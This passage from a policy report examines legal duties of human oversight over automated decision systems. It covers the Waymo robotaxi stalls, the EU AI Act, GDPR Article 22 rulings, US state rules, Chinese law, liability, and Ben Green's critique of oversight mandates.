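| Cause | Undisclosed by the operator | Waymo's account, within days |
| Time and place of each stoppage | Unpublished | Filed with the regulator, but confidential |
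| Official response | Freeze and review, known from unnamed sources | Public filings and a hearing with Waymo's managers |

Waymo disclosed only some information, partly under pressure. In January it would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later gave the regulator three key figures for publication but claimed that the details were confidential. The city therefore can't check whether cars tended to stop near fire stations or hospitals, which it needs to know to plan for the next emergency. In China, the obvious place for such information would be the promised official findings.

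American regulators were slower to impose consequences. Waymo resumed service a day after suspending it, while two California agencies looked into the incident. In May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles. From July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but the person who answers also needs to be able to get the car moved.

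All seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate. Companies may fear that competitors would learn from the number, or that customers would think the cars less autonomous. But regulators need it to judge whether a fleet has enough staff. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help an hour, 25 of the 70 assistants are busy on an ordinary day, and demand can almost triple before a queue forms. If each car needs a minute, 50 are busy, and a 40% increase in demand would occupy all 70.

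## Legal duties of human oversight in Europe, the United States and China

Most laws on human oversight set out what a reviewer must know and be allowed to do, but they rarely limit how many cases one person may handle or set the share of errors that person must catch. A robotaxi company, for example, can have remote staff on duty and still have too few to help its cars.

### The AI Act, clause by clause

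The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that helps decide who gets a public benefit, a job or a loan. Purely military systems are exempt. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current oversight rules, which require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with safeguards that match the risk. A maker can build the safeguards into the system or leave some to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

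The article then lists what reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong. Some of Centcom's Maven users lacked this understanding, though the AI Act would not have covered them.

Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest clause, because awareness does little by itself. Wrong advice from a language model still misled the doctors in the trial, who had been trained in AI literacy. A maker could comply by putting a warning in the manual, even if reviewers kept accepting most wrong outputs.

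Human reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A radiologist who took the top score in the Swedish screening trial to mean near-certain cancer would have been wrong about 13 of every 14 women who received it. Reviewers must also be free to ignore the system, override it or reverse its output. Dutch benefits officials could override a risk score, but they had no means of interpreting it.

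Finally, reviewers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". A halt can itself be dangerous, as it was for the cars in Wuhan that stopped in fast traffic.

An extra rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the law's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. Separate confirmation is meant to keep the second person from simply repeating the first one's verdict. A wrong match by police, migration, border or asylum authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation, but the rule does not apply to them where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

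The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human review to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the regulator. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, a short period given that in the Dutch scandal more than three years passed between the model's introduction and the tip that led the data protection authority to ask questions.

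Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. Checklists are cheap, but the Dutch arrangement could have passed much of one, because trained officials reviewed each selected case and had the authority to overrule the model. An experiment with planted errors would have been harder to pass, but it is much more expensive.

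### A delay of at least 16 months

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

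A system already in use when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by August 2030, according to the timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). A benefits office that introduced a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for almost three years before Article 14 applied.

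### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law on privacy, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must normally be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

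The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding an employee who signs whatever the computer proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When she asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, cited trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

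The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a breach does not depend on someone complaining. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

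The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. Its reach is less certain when an agency both calculates a score and acts on it, because the agency can't say that it lacks information about how the score was calculated.

It is also hard to tell from agreement rates whether officials rely too strongly on a score. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, and a careful official catches 60% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct labels. That official agrees with the model in 96.3% of cases. An official who overturned 3.7% of labels at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only 3.7% of the errors. To find out whether officials are really reviewing the model's decisions, a court has to look at what they read and how long they took, or at their results on cases with known answers.

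In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case brought by drivers whom Uber had cut off over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court concluded that their involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting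 rules* lists several amendments to the GDPR, but none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks with the European Parliament begin only once Parliament has adopted its own position. The existing text therefore remains in force for now.

### American rules by state and sector

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act or Article 22 of the GDPR. A reviewer's legal duties depend on the state and the kind of decision.

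Health insurance has some of the clearest rules. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI, but the AI must consider the patient's own medical history and cannot rely only on data about groups.

A rule like this is easy to satisfy formally without a proper review. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if the figures are right, doctors formally made every decision but had no time to read the files. An Arizona law passed in 2025 addresses this more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgement before refusing a claim, without relying solely on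 anyone else's recommendation.

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most demanding definitions of human involvement. Its regulations cover technology that replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and companies must comply from January 2027. A company is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the output, has the authority to change the decision, and analyses the output together with other relevant information. The definition goes further than Article 14 because it requires reviewers to carry out the review as well as be able to do so.

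California passed a law in 2026 against firing workers on the output of AI alone. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject that he considered too broad. How much the new law protects workers depends on what "alone" means. If a manager's click is enough to count as a human decision, employers can easily comply. American courts have no ruling like the one on Uber's staff to draw on. Since 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit of hiring software, but no human review.

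Spatola points to new frameworks for public agencies in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which combine lists of the systems in use, impact assessments, central supervision and human review. He considers them real progress, but warns that human review could become "procedural theater" if agencies never test whether officials can still detect errors after months of using a system. American courts have sometimes accepted a person's presence as sufficient oversight. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, even though its maker kept the method secret. The court relied on judges' freedom to disagree with the score and required written warnings about its limits.

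### Chinese law and the courts' own software

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. Organisations that make automated decisions must be transparent and produce fair results. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

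The European and Chinese rules differ mainly in who has to act first. The CJEU reads the European rule as a ban, while the Chinese rule, Article 24, gives individuals a right to refuse, which they cannot use if they do not know that software rejected their application. Article 24 also doesn't specify what a human reviewer must know or be able to do, so whether an official who signs everything counts as a reviewer is an open question in China too.

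In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the judicial system. It allows AI to assist judges but never to replace them, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only as a reference. They may choose whether to use AI help and may stop at any time, and they remain responsible for the judgment.

The same opinion supports software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. This reverses the usual roles, since the software reviews the judge. Some courts have tried systems that compare a proposed sentence with earlier ones and raise an alert if the difference is too large. This is reasonable because courts in different places can punish the same offence very differently, and an unusual sentence may be a slip or a sign of corruption.

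An unusual judgment can be right. Suppose the software flags 100 draft judgments, of which 30 contain a mistake and 70 reflect unusual facts. Judges who examined each alert carefully could correct the 30 and keep the 70, but judges who changed every flagged draft to avoid trouble would spoil the 70. Chinese judges can be held responsible for their decisions for life, so a judge whose supervisor can see the alerts has a strong reason to conform. A formal right to ignore the software may do little to counter this pressure. To find out, researchers would need to know how often judges keep a flagged judgment and what happens to those judges afterwards.

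National policy meanwhile pushes organisations to adopt AI quickly. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The state-run Global Times reports that over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI by October 2026, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, called that month for deepening the plan. Article 24 and the court's opinion still apply, but managers with adoption targets have no comparable target for the errors that reviewers catch.

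### Enforcement

The maximum fines are large in the EU and China and modest for a single violation in California.

| Rule | What it demands of human review | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reviewers who can understand, override and stop the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automation alone, with exceptions | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
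| China's Article 24 | Explanation and a right to refuse, on request | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| California's privacy regulations | A person who analyses the output and other information | About $8,000 per intentional violation |

The California figure can grow quickly, because a company that treats 10,000 people unlawfully may have committed 10,000 violations.

Europe has the most visible enforcement record, although nearly all of it comes from the GDPR. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021, partly because riders had no proper way to have a person review its algorithms' decisions about them. Nobody can yet know how regulators will enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined under the Act. Where they can, a fine moves public money from one state body to another,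 as it did when the Dutch tax authority was fined.

In the United States, enforcement depends on state regulators, attorneys general and private lawsuits. Lawsuits can force a company to reveal how its reviewers work, which a regulator's checklist may not do. The rules are less secure because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

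Evidence from China is limited. The authorities do enforce the privacy law. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, but mainly for collecting data unlawfully, so the case is little evidence of how they treat human review. It is hard to find published cases in which someone successfully refused an automated decision under Article 24. This could be because companies comply, people don't know about the right, or disputes end without publication. The law also formally covers state bodies, but outsiders have few ways to check whether other parts of the state enforce it against them.

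### Who pays for a confident error

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to win compensation, which fines do not provide. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, poor provision for human oversight could therefore help a victim win damages.

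The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can blame the reviewer. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of that from the third party. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under the European rule, bystanders who proved a defect could claim the whole amount from the manufacturer.

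A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This may be difficult to prove when a well-calibrated model makes an error. If a model is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, it will still make some errors, and a court might find that users should have expected them. A model that is right only 85% of the time when it reports 97% confidence looks much more like a defective product. Claimants could therefore cite poor calibration as evidence of a defect if someone has measured it.

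The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a family that lost its benefits because of a false alarm could not claim under it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Such claims now depend mostly on national law.

Under the ordinary rules of professional negligence, a doctor or lawyer is liable for falling below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a model's confidence did little to excuse two lawyers who submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real and been told that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The fine was for misleading the court, not for negligence, but the same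 reasoning applies to negligence because a competent lawyer would have looked the decisions up.

Cases are harder when the reviewer can't look up the answer. A radiologist who follows a wrong AI finding can argue that most colleagues would have done the same, while one who overrides a correct finding leaves a record of having ignored it. If courts treat the second mistake more harshly, radiologists will have a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it, and would catch fewer of its errors. Courts could reduce this problem by judging whether the radiologist examined the image properly, whether or not they followed the AI.

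The rules for claiming compensation from a state depend on the country. EU governments must compensate people for sufficiently serious breaches of EU law that directly cause them loss, and the GDPR lets victims of unlawful data processing claim compensation, including for distress. China's State Compensation Law covers some unlawful official acts, such as wrongful fines and detention. In the United States, governments are immune from many claims unless they consent to being sued.

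From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. A later review found that about 85% of some 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong. Where staff had also been involved, 44% of about 22,600 were still wrong. The comparison slightly favours human review, although the staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Seven years later, in 2022, the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million.

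### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green of the University of Michigan is the best-known critic of these laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and finds that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he reviews suggests that people mostly cannot. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on one practical reason, that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases.

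His other, political objection is that an agency can more easily adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm if it can point to a human reviewer who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. An oversight rule could therefore leave people worse off than no rule if it leads a government to use a system it would otherwise have rejected.

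Green proposes a two-stage process that shifts the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. A benefits office, for example, would have to test its officials on wrong labels before launch and publish how many they caught. If they caught 20%, the office could not present their oversight as a safeguard.

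Evidence from breast screening refutes only the broad version of Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Swedish radiologists, who were experts and could examine the image themselves, often overruled the AI's strongest warnings. But the example fits Green's proposal rather well, because the researchers tested the whole arrangement in a randomised trial.

Defenders of oversight mandates can also point to Robodebt, which sent most of its demands without an official checking them, and to Michigan, where the software was wrong more often when it acted alone. Even weak review may prevent some harm while a better system of approval is being built. Green could answer that neither scheme should have gone ahead, but many governments will not wait for evidence, and a reviewer who catches 20% of errors still helps the families affected.

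Oversight laws also don't always shift blame downwards. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the CJEU used Article 22 to hold SCHUFA responsible for its own scores. The Amsterdam court used the same article to hold Uber responsible for a review process that existed mainly in name. Article 14 also describes human oversight as particularly relevant where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, so oversight is meant to supplement the rules on data and accuracy. Green's criticism applies more strongly to policies where the human reviewer is the only safeguard.

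Human reviewers also do more than catch errors. A claimant may want to explain her situation to someone who can act on it, which is a reason to give her a right to be heard by a person. But that reason doesn't justify counting the reviewer as protection against wrong labels unless someone has measured the effect.

The democratic stage of Green's proposal is less convincing than the evidence stage. The Dutch crackdown on fraud and Robodebt both had political backing, so a vote might well have approved them. The evidence stage would have protected people better, because checking a few hundred cases could have exposed Robodebt's averaging rule, whatever voters thought of benefit fraud.

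Such evidence also goes out of date. A software update can change which errors a model makes, and an official who was alert during a two-week test may be less alert after a year of correct labels. An agency that followed Green's approach would have to repeat the test after every major update and at intervals in between. Each time, officials would have to work through their normal caseload without being told which files were planted.
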